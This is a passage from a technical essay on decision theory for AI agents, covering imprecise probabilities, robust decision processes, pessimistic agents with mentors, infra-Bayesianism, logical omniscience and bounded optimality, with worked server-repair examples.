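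That is consistent and takes little compute, but the agent achieves it by discarding a good record that supported a probability of 0.5 for model 1. In Ellsberg's urn, a set that is rectangular for the announcement would let the chance of red be anything from 1/9 to 1, even though 30 of the 90 balls are known to be red. The restriction makes sense when the beliefs are unconnected, as they might be for faults in two unrelated machines. Applying the restriction is no easier for a program than for a person, because someone still has to know in advance what the agent will observe and in what order.

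Finally, an agent's past choices can limit its present ones. A program has an advantage here because it can keep two sets of probabilities, which answers Elga's objection about the poncho. It uses one set to report how likely H is on the evidence, and that set stays at 0.3 to 0.7. It uses the other to choose, and that set narrows to between 0.6 and 0.7 when the agent refuses bet A. Bet B then has an expected value of at least 5, so the agent accepts it. If the agent also judges whole plans by one member of the set at a time, it never pays to cover the lamp, because Good's theorem applies to each member. The agent's choices then depend on its history, as they do under Thornley's policy against money pumps.

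A worse problem is that an arbitrary early choice can constrain the agent's later choices. Mahtani imagines someone who buys a ticket at 51 cents, loses it when the bookmaker's slips blow away, and is then offered another at 50 cents. Narrowing would oblige them to buy, even though the evidence doesn't require it. This is harmless over a few cents, but an agent that refused a small bet on Monday shouldn't have to treat H as at least 60 per cent likely on Friday, when a customer's data depends on it. Resetting the action set at the end of each job prevents this, but the agent can then still pass up a sure gain when the two bets fall in different jobs.

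## Learning to act when no model is correct

The server agent's range from 0.3 to 0.7 came from repair records someone else kept. An agent that works for years has to learn mostly from its own experience, and Bayesian learning gives few guarantees about the agent's behavior if all its models are wrong. Researchers have tried several ways to recover some guarantees by having the agent learn what it can and plan for the worst case in whatever it can't learn.

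### Robust decision processes

Theorists of reinforcement learning usually describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The process has a list of states, and the current state and the agent's act together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In 2005 Garud Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui replaced these exact probabilities with sets. The value of a state s is then

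V(s) = maxₐ min Σₜ p(t) · [r(s, a, t) + γV(t)]

where t is the next state, r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The minimum runs over every p in the set for that state and act.

Suppose a slow server either recovers, which is worth 100, or crashes, which is worth 0. If the agent restarts it, the chance of recovery is between 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent moves some of the server's traffic elsewhere, the chance is exactly 0.7. Restarting is worth 60 at worst and moving traffic is worth 70, so the agent moves the traffic. When it considers an earlier act that might leave the server slow, it counts that outcome as worth 70, before any discount. It can work backwards this way because the credal set is rectangular, meaning the worst case can be different at every step.

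Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that this method assumes the agent already knows the approximate probabilities in every state, which it needs to construct the sets. To learn them, the agent would have to visit every state, including the failure states that a robust policy is supposed to avoid. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that most later work trains the agent in a simulator and allows for a limited distance between the simulator and the real world. This approach requires a simulator within that distance.

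### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent with a Bayesian prior over a countable class of models. Each model's predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent does not need a finite list of states. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest. If four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, an agent with a β of 0.95 considers the first three, and one with a β of 0.8 considers the first two.

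A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it would learn very little alone. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. Before each act, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and works out how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent lets the mentor act if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

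Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an act with reward 1 and an act with reward ½, the agent eventually chooses the better act more than half the time, whatever its β.

Their main safety result is about events that have never happened. For any such event E that is simple enough to detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, even if its designers couldn't have described E. The proof uses a doomsday model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two models predict everything equally well, so evidence never changes their relative weights. As long as the doomsday model is among those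 the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes E first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true model and c is the doomsday model's weight as a fraction of w.

The pessimism this requires can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone at first would help, because the true model would gain weight. With w close to 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

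The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent this cautious would also let the mentor be the first to try a harmless new repair. The theorem also assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter can make the class large enough that this is easy to accept, but then nobody can compute the posterior. The result is useful for an agent whose class includes a correct model and whose surroundings contain traps, but not for an agent whose models are all wrong.

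### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism handles wrong models by requiring less of each hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) introduced it in 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* sets the goal that an agent should behave well if its environment has some easily computed properties, even if nobody could compute the whole environment.

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. It doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a rule too complicated for the agent to compute. The hypothesis is the set of all probability functions on which the even bits are certain to be 0. A Bayesian who averaged those functions would also get a prediction for the odd bits, which could be badly wrong. The set is true if it contains the real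 environment, and it can do so even if every model the agent could run is false.

The agent has many of these hypotheses and a prior weight for each. It scores a policy π by

V(π) = Σₕ w(h) · min Eₚ(π)

where the minimum runs over the probability functions p in hypothesis h. The agent therefore averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. As it gathers evidence, it can learn which hypotheses hold and exploit them.

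This makes an infra-Bayesian agent less timid than a maxmin agent with a single wide set, such as the one that left a broken server alone in case its disk was failing. Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent gives the failing disk a prior weight of 0.05 and the other 0.95 to the set in which the credence in model 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The rollback then scores 0.95 × 45 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −7.25, doing nothing scores −21.25 and either fix scores −21.5. The agent rolls back, and would do so for any weight on the failing disk below one sixth. A hypothesis that makes every act equally disastrous lowers all the scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

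But someone has to supply the weight of 0.05, and a designer who couldn't weight two repair records may have no better grounds for weighting whole sets. That designer can merge the sets into one, but the agent is then an ordinary maxmin agent again. Infra-Bayesianism lets the designer use weights where there is evidence for them and omit them elsewhere, but the designer still has to decide where the evidence supports them.

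### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

Updating every member of a credal set by Bayes' rule can make a maxmin agent abandon its plan. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the problem, and their solution, with a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no grounds for weighting them:

- In Copy, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 if it doesn't.
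- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, saying "tails" earns 1 and saying "heads" earns 0.

The agent has four possible policies:

| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the other side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

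Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. This had probability ½ in both environments, so an ordinary update leaves the agent with the same two environments. Either answer earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so the agent is now indifferent, although "tails" was clearly the better plan before the toss.

The agent has forgotten what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by adding two numbers to each probability function. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version for finite problems. Each member of the set is a weighted measure with an offset, and gives a reward function f the value

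a(f) = λ · E(f) + b

where E is the expectation under an ordinary probability function, λ is the weight and b is the offset. The lower expectation of f is the smallest a(f) in the set, and the agent picks the policy for which it is highest. If the set starts out as an ordinary credal set, every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

After an observation L, the update for each member is

λ → λ · P(L)

b → b + λ · (expected reward from the branches that L ruled out)

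where P(L) is the probability that member gave to L, and the reward from a branch counts in proportion to that branch's probability. The member's probability function also becomes conditional on L, as in an ordinary update. Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This doesn't change the ranking of its acts.

In the example, λ becomes ½ in both environments. The agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails, which would have earned 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. The offsets are half of these, 0.5 and 0.25. Before rescaling, the agent's two options after seeing heads are worth:

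| Answer | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | ½ · 1 + 0.5 = 1 | ½ · 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | ½ · 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | ½ · 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. The weight λ serves the same purpose as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. If an environment had given heads a probability of only 0.01, its λ would be 0.01, and its score would hardly depend on what the agent said next.

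The same calculation protects the agent from the trader in Ellsberg's urn example, who sold it a ticket on black or yellow and, after announcing that the ball wasn't yellow, offered to swap it back for a ticket on red or yellow. Let b be the earlier chance of black, so that the chance of yellow was 2/3 − b. Both tickets would have paid 1 on yellow, so the offset for each is 2/3 − b. The ticket on black or yellow is then worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 whatever b is. The ticket on red or yellow is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent refuses the swap.

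If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every act still available, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The update also maps straight lines to straight lines, so a program only needs to store and update the corners of the set.

The offset makes an agent's beliefs depend on its goals. To calculate it, the agent has to know what it would have done in branches that never happened and what reward it would have received there. Two agents that started with the same set and saw the same evidence would hold different beliefs if they had different reward functions. If a designer changes an agent's goal halfway through a job, the agent's stored offsets are wrong. An agent that also has to tell people how likely something is should therefore keep an ordinary credal set for that purpose.

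### Bets against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to argue that Bayesian agents have trouble with opponents that can predict them. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The predictor knows both answers and how the agent would bet on each question, and it chooses which question to ask. The agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

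The Bayesian in the example assumes that its bet has nothing to do with the true answer to the question it hears. It expects to gain ½ × 1.1 − ½ × 1 = 0.05, so it bets. But if it would be wrong about either question, the predictor asks that one. The Bayesian is right about both only a quarter of the time, so its real expectation is

¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475

a round. The infra-Bayesian agent's set includes every way in which the choice of question might depend on the answers. Whatever pair of bets it considers, some member of the set has the predictor always picking a question it will get wrong. Betting is therefore worth −0.475 at worst, while refusing is always worth 0, so the agent refuses. The post calls the game a Dutch book, meaning a guaranteed loss, though the Bayesian does win one round in four.

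Refusing is the best response only if the agent has no private source of randomness. If it hears the question and then answers by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee, it will be right half the time whichever question it gets. Its expected gain is then 0.05 under every member of the set, so betting is better even by the worst-case rule. Diffractor and Vanessa deliberately don't assume that an agent has such a coin. Its random number generator might be biased or insecure, and a tiny robot might have room only for one that others can predict. These are reasonable worries, but a program with a good hardware generator would give up that expected gain by refusing.

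A Bayesian with a different prior would refuse too. Let q be its credence that it will lose three bets out of four however it answers. Its expected gain is

0.05 · (1 − q) − 0.475 · q = 0.05 − 0.525q

which is negative once q is above about 0.095. The post allows that a Bayesian could escape by dropping its assumption about causes, but describes the result as an odd picture of the world. In a game against a predictor, that picture is accurate. A reinforcement learner would also find it an ordinary model, since it says only that most bets lose. Even a Bayesian that started with q at 0.01 would learn to refuse after about 20 rounds, having lost about 9. The game is therefore evidence against leaving predictors out of an agent's prior, which designers could easily do, and much weaker evidence against having a prior.

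Predictors also appear in Newcomb's problem. In the version that Aryal and colleagues used, a transparent box holds 1, and an opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right with probability α, the average payoff is 10α for taking only the opaque box and 11 − 10α for taking both, so taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose the better policy at every accuracy they tried. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, and choosing the policy with the highest ordinary expected reward would have led to the same choices.

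Standard reinforcement learning models describe how an environment responds to actions, and can't directly express that a prediction matches the agent's policy. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism solves this by including every prediction the predictor might have made in the agent's set, and having the agent imagine an infinite reward if the prediction is false. The worst case is then always one in which the prediction is correct, so the agent picks the policy that does best against an accurate predictor.

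This doesn't work if both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the first behind when the second is full. If the predictor leaves the second box empty, the agent can never prove the prediction wrong.

### Regret against the best guarantee

A dynamically consistent agent might still learn nothing useful, so Appel and Kosoy set out to prove how fast an agent can learn. They first had to choose a benchmark. Theorists who study adversarial environments usually compare an agent with the act that would have done best in hindsight. In robust decision processes, the regret on that measure can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so Appel and Kosoy use the best value that a true hypothesis guarantees:

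regret = T · maxₐ min Eₚ(a) − expected total reward

Here T is the number of rounds, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the minimum runs over the probability functions p that the hypothesis allows for act a. A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within it. The environment can change from round to round and react to the agent's earlier acts. The measure uses the environment that is worst for the agent among those the hypothesis allows.

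For example, suppose it is true that fix 1 works at least 70 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 repairs, the benchmark is 700 successes. An agent that averages 690 has a regret of 10, even if fix 1 would have worked 800 times. If it is also true that fix 2 works at least 75 per cent of the time, an agent with low regret on both hypotheses must average nearly 750. The agent therefore does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, without needing a complete description of the world.

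The learning algorithm resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has an account that bets against the market's forecast whenever the forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm picks its forecasts so that the total money in the accounts stays the same. If the forecasts kept falling outside a true hypothesis's set, its account would keep growing. No account can hold more than the total, so these errors have to become rare.

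One more account bets that rewards will be lower than the market's forecast, because without it the agent could stay too optimistic. For example, a forecast that a fix will work 90 per cent of the time is consistent with the hypothesis that it works at least 70 per cent of the time, even if the true rate is 80 per cent. With reliable forecasts, the agent can choose acts that either earn close to the guaranteed value or help it tell the hypotheses apart.

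For robust decision processes with S states, A acts and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order

H · √(S³AT)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The bound covers processes in which at least one permitted environment never lets the agent expect more than 1 in total from the rest of an episode. Regret per episode falls towards zero as T grows, and it falls faster than under the best earlier bound, which grew with T to the power 2/3. It can still take a long time. With 20 states, 4 acts and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound reaches 0.1 per episode after about 320 million episodes. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient either, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows only with √T remains an open question.

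In 2023, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* described the general guarantees then provable for infra-Bayesian agents as "pretty weak". The newer bounds partly answer that criticism for agents that start afresh in each episode. An agent that can permanently delete a customer's data on its first day doesn't get a fresh start. Cohen and Hutter note that such traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

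The guarantee also depends on having a hypothesis that is both true and useful. "Anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing, while a more useful hypothesis, such as "a rollback restores service at least 45 per cent of the time", would be false if the power supply were failing. The designer no longer needs a model of everything, which is an improvement over assuming realizability, but does need some useful claims that stay true when the unexpected happens.

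### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it mainly on bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms, each of which gives a reward with some probability. As a check, they first gave their agent a single measure and the same prior as a Bayesian agent. The two agents' results matched exactly in four bandits, as the theory requires.

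In the next test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process resets both probabilities before every pull, so past results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 a pull, when the second arm's probability is 0.4 and the first's is 0.7. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. An agent certain that the first arm is better can have a regret of 0.5 a pull. But this prior is unusually rigid, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second arm. The test shows that an agent can act on the ranges alone, and that a Bayesian's choice depends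 on a prior the ranges don't supply, but it doesn't show that a Bayesian with a sensible prior would do worse.

The most informative experiment contains a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and judges each policy by the worse of the two cases, though it has the same prior as the Bayesian agents about which arm is which.

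Some of the Bayesian agents are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm that looks best, and the others use Thompson sampling. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
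| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. A greedy Bayesian with a badly wrong prior had a catastrophe in 65 per cent of runs, and Thompson sampling hardly helped. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times the median regret of the greedy Bayesian.

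The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Such a pull yields 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than a pull of the other arm. The misinformed Bayesian's median regret of 609.6 therefore corresponds to about 63 of these pulls. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm on about 99 of its 100 pulls. Because it rarely pulled the better arm, it gathered little of the evidence that might have shown that arm to be safe.

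A moderately cautious prior would have prevented most of the catastrophes. A greedy Bayesian with credence r that the world is risky values the higher-reward arm at 0.7 − 10r, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 once r is above 0.04. A Bayesian that started at 0.05 would therefore have favoured the lower-reward arm, as the infra-Bayesian agent did, and would have lost a similar amount of reward in safe worlds. The prior that failed was 0.01, when the true value was 0.99. A designer willing to assign a trap at least a 4 per cent chance gets no extra protection here from a set. The set is useful to someone who can't defend any number and would rather lose more than half the reward in a safe world than risk the trap.

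The infra-Bayesian agent was also safe only because its designers had included risky worlds among its hypotheses. Without those worlds, it would have pulled the trapped arm as readily as a Bayesian agent that gave them no weight. The designers could have used a looser hypothesis that allowed either arm to do anything, but then both arms would have had the same worst case.

These problems were small, with a few hypotheses and no state carried over from one choice to the next. None required planning several dependent steps, where the offset should matter most, and Aryal and colleagues leave such problems to later work. They also report that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the experiments don't yet show the kind of learning that Appel and Kosoy's theorem guarantees.

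## Setting a standard for an agent that cannot compute everything

More experience doesn't help an agent that already has the evidence it needs but hasn't worked out what it implies, such as the server agent with six hours of logs to trace. Real software like this has to decide how long to spend on the logs, and SEU is no use for that decision because it assumes coherent credences. If the logs imply that model 1 is right, an agent with coherent credences that is certain of the logs is already certain of model 1, so it applies fix 1 at once and earns 100.

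### Why coherent credences require unlimited thought

The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A provable statement follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of a true claim about the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. The agent has to be certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience.

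People don't meet this standard. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, so a coherent person would win the £100 by giving it.

Logical omniscience also makes it harder to argue for SEU from sure losses. If an agent has credence 0.6 in a theorem, someone who has the proof can pay it 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the theorem is true. The agent is then certain to lose 0.4. To rule out every such loss, it would have to know every theorem that the people it bets with might know. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with this observation.

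Even storing coherent beliefs is hard. The textbook considers a robot with beliefs and desires about only 50 independent propositions. These can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, and without further assumptions the robot needs a credence and a utility for each. Engineers reduce the number of values needed by assuming some structure. For example, with 100 possible states and ten time steps, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. If the next state depends only on the current one, and always in the same way, about 10,000 numbers are enough to calculate the probability of any history. According to the textbook, even this usually doesn't make exact updating and maximising feasible, so engineers also take shortcuts such as looking only a few steps ahead.

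An ideal agent never has a reason to calculate. Suppose it can turn left, turn right, or work out which is better. Working it out takes effort and can't give the agent any new information, so one of the two turns is always a better option. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use an example to show why this is a problem for real agents. The agent must choose between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under Bayesian theory, it should just take whichever is larger, which means calculating the digit. Nobody can do that, and someone who can't predict such digits better than a coin toss should obviously take the 0.6.

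### What the intractability results show

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of the input. If a problem is NP-hard, no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has settled the question. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski for the claim that maximising expected utility is intractable in this sense, so that no general method can pick the best act in every situation in polynomial time.

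In reply to results like this, the cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford suggested that people might behave as if they maximised expected utility without doing the calculation, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics.

In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) considered five things it could mean for an agent to behave as if it maximised expected utility, and concluded that none of them avoids the problem of intractability. Finding the best act for every situation is intractable whatever method the agent uses. A habit or neural network that quickly picked the best act in every situation would be a fast method for a problem that has none. Evolution or training could work out the answers in advance, but only for situations that have already come up, and people keep meeting new ones. Rules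 of thumb are fast, but they give the wrong answer in infinitely many cases, so an agent that relies on them isn't behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

The remaining option, an approximation with a guaranteed limit on its error, doesn't help in general either, because most ways of approximating Bayesian inference are as hard as exact inference when the problems can take any form.

These results are about methods that must work for every input. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can be fast and accurate on a restricted class of problems even if the general problem is intractable. The server agent, for example, has only four repairs and two models, so it can find the best act for a given credence with eight multiplications. We also can't tell from NP-hardness how long a problem of ordinary size will take. A designer can therefore conclude from these proofs that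 no agent, even one that never tries to calculate expected utility, will maximise it on every problem, but not that an agent will do badly at its job.

The results leave expected utility intact as a criterion for judging acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that habits, plans and obedience can help an agent meet the criterion with little deliberation, especially if the agent values them somewhat for their own sake. A person who likes sticking to plans can walk to the shop without reconsidering at every corner. This is risky for an artificial agent, because an agent that values its plan for its own sake will accept some losses to keep following it after it has stopped making sense.

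### Charging for thought

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed that agents should follow type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." In the 1980s, Eric Horvitz studied flexible algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed ways for a program to estimate how a single computation might change its next action.

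The value of a computation c is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus what the computation costs:

VOC(c) = E[ maxₐ EU(a | result of c) ] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c)

Suppose the server agent can run a quick analysis of its logs. It costs 8, because the server stays down for another hour, and it names the right model 80 per cent of the time, whichever model is right. The agent then applies the matching fix. Under either model, this has an expected utility of

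0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · 0 − 8 = 72

| Credence in model 1 | Best immediate act | Analyse first | Value of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 72 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 75 | 72 | −3 |

The agent can say only that its credence in model 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but that is enough to justify the hour of analysis. No immediate act is worth more than 70 at any credence in that range, so maximality, E-admissibility and maxmin all require the analysis. They also agree on what to do afterwards, although they disagreed on this case without the analysis. If the analysis indicates model 1, the agent's range moves to between about 0.63 and 0.90. Fix 1 is then worth at least 63, compared with 45 for the rollback and at most 37 for fix 2.

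This depends on the analysis being equally reliable under both models. If it were right 90 per cent of the time under model 1 and 70 per cent under model 2, analysing would be worth 68 at a credence of 0.3, less than the 70 from applying fix 2 immediately.

An agent that considers one computation at a time can also stop too soon. Suppose its credence in model 1 is 0.7, and it can run checks that are right 65 per cent of the time and each reduce utility by 1. If one check indicates model 2, the credence falls only to about 0.56, and the agent still applies fix 1. A single check can't change the choice, so its net value is −1. But if two independent checks both indicate model 2, the credence falls to about 0.40 and the agent switches to fix 2. The chance of switching raises expected utility by 4.1, which is more than the 2 lost by running both checks, so the agent should start checking.

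Language-model agents face this kind of choice whenever they can reason longer or attempt a problem several times before acting. A rule that stops as soon as the next step looks unlikely to change the answer would skip the checks in this example. But repeated attempts by one model are a poor substitute for independent checks, because the attempts can share mistakes the model learned in training. If the second check always repeated the first, running both would gain nothing and lose 2.

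### Judging whole programs

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. At a credence of 0.7, the quick analysis is worth 2. If estimating that value lowers the agent's utility by 3, the agent would do better to skip the estimate, but it can't know this without making another estimate, which also lowers its utility. This regress worried Savage. Russell and Subramanian add in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best way to deliberate is often harder than the original decision.

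One solution is to judge the program that does the deliberating. The designer compares complete programs, including any rules for when to deliberate and when to stop, and counts all the time each program uses. A program meets the standard if it does better than the other programs that the same machine could run, without having to justify its own stopping rule.

Suppose good records support a credence of 0.5 in model 1 for half of all repair jobs and 0.95 for the other half.

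| Program | Jobs at 0.5 | Jobs at 0.95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never analyse | 50 | 95 | 72.5 |
| Always analyse, then combine the result with the credence | 72 | 87 | 79.5 |
| Spend 3 deciding whether to analyse | 69 | 92 | 80.5 |

Deciding whether to think is only just worthwhile here. If that decision cost more than 4, the designer should have the agent analyse every time. The designer could also consider a program that decides whether to make that decision, but has no reason to add further levels once they stop raising the average.

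Russell and Subramanian call the winning program bounded-optimal. For a machine M, it is

l* = argmax Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

where the maximum is over all programs l that M can run, the sum is over the environments E the agent might face, p(E) is the designer's probability for each, and V is the utility of what happens when M runs l in E. In chess, a program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but its clock would run out long before. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, so unlike perfect play, this standard is one that some program meets.

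They also worked out the best program for some simple cases in which the agent has several procedures for choosing an act. Each procedure takes a known time t and leads to an act of known average quality q.

If waiting reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c per hour, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the procedure's quality and t is its running time in hours. When c is 8, the quick analysis is worth 80 − 8 = 72 and the complete six-hour trace is worth 100 − 48 = 52. The trace is better when c is less than 4. If there is a known deadline and waiting doesn't reduce the value before then, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

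An uncertain deadline complicates the choice, because the most accurate procedure may not have the highest expected value. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a machine reads addresses on letters and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the machine has procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The most accurate procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the middle one alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as does running all three in order of speed and using the best answer available when the deadline arrives.

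For harder problems, Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman also model the decision as a choice between programs, and they count resources such as running time against each program. Memory limits can also change which choice is best. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, players with unlimited reasoning always defect, but Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited enough memory can sustain near-complete cooperation.

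*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that Halpern and Pass still use probabilities to describe the results of unfinished computations. Estimates made in limited time can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because checking that they do also takes computation. The objection is serious for an agent that must produce such estimates as it works, but weaker against a designer who tests the quick analysis on past faults, because the designer only has to measure how often it was right.

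### Who finds the good program?

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people under the name resource rationality. On their view, people use rules of thumb that achieve a good balance between the quality of a decision and the cost of making it. In symbols, a resource-rational rule h maximises

E[ u(act chosen by h) ] − cost(h)

People don't solve this problem each time they choose. Lieder and Griffiths think that for most decisions evolution has already found a good method.

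Rich and colleagues reply that this only moves the difficulty to designing the agent. In their general design problem, one is given the situations an agent will face and a way of scoring its acts, and must find a design that scores at least some minimum on average and stays within a resource limit. They prove that this is NP-hard for resource-rational designs, because a fast general method for it would also solve a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even if the design only has to be "good enough", since the proof allows the minimum score to be low. They argue that evolution doesn't avoid the problem by varying designs randomly, because random search faces the same limits.

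A classical expected utility maximiser is easy to specify, because a short program can list every act, evaluate each one and pick the best. But that program would take far too long to run, and finding an agent that is both fast and good may be intractable.

The same reasoning applies to training a neural network, which is also a search for a good program. But like the earlier results, this reasoning concerns methods that work for every possible design problem. The designer of a repair agent has one problem and can compare a dozen programs on a thousand past faults. The best of the dozen may be far from bounded-optimal, and the proof is a good reason not to claim otherwise. But the designer can still measure whether that program beats the software already in use.

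### Credences as prices

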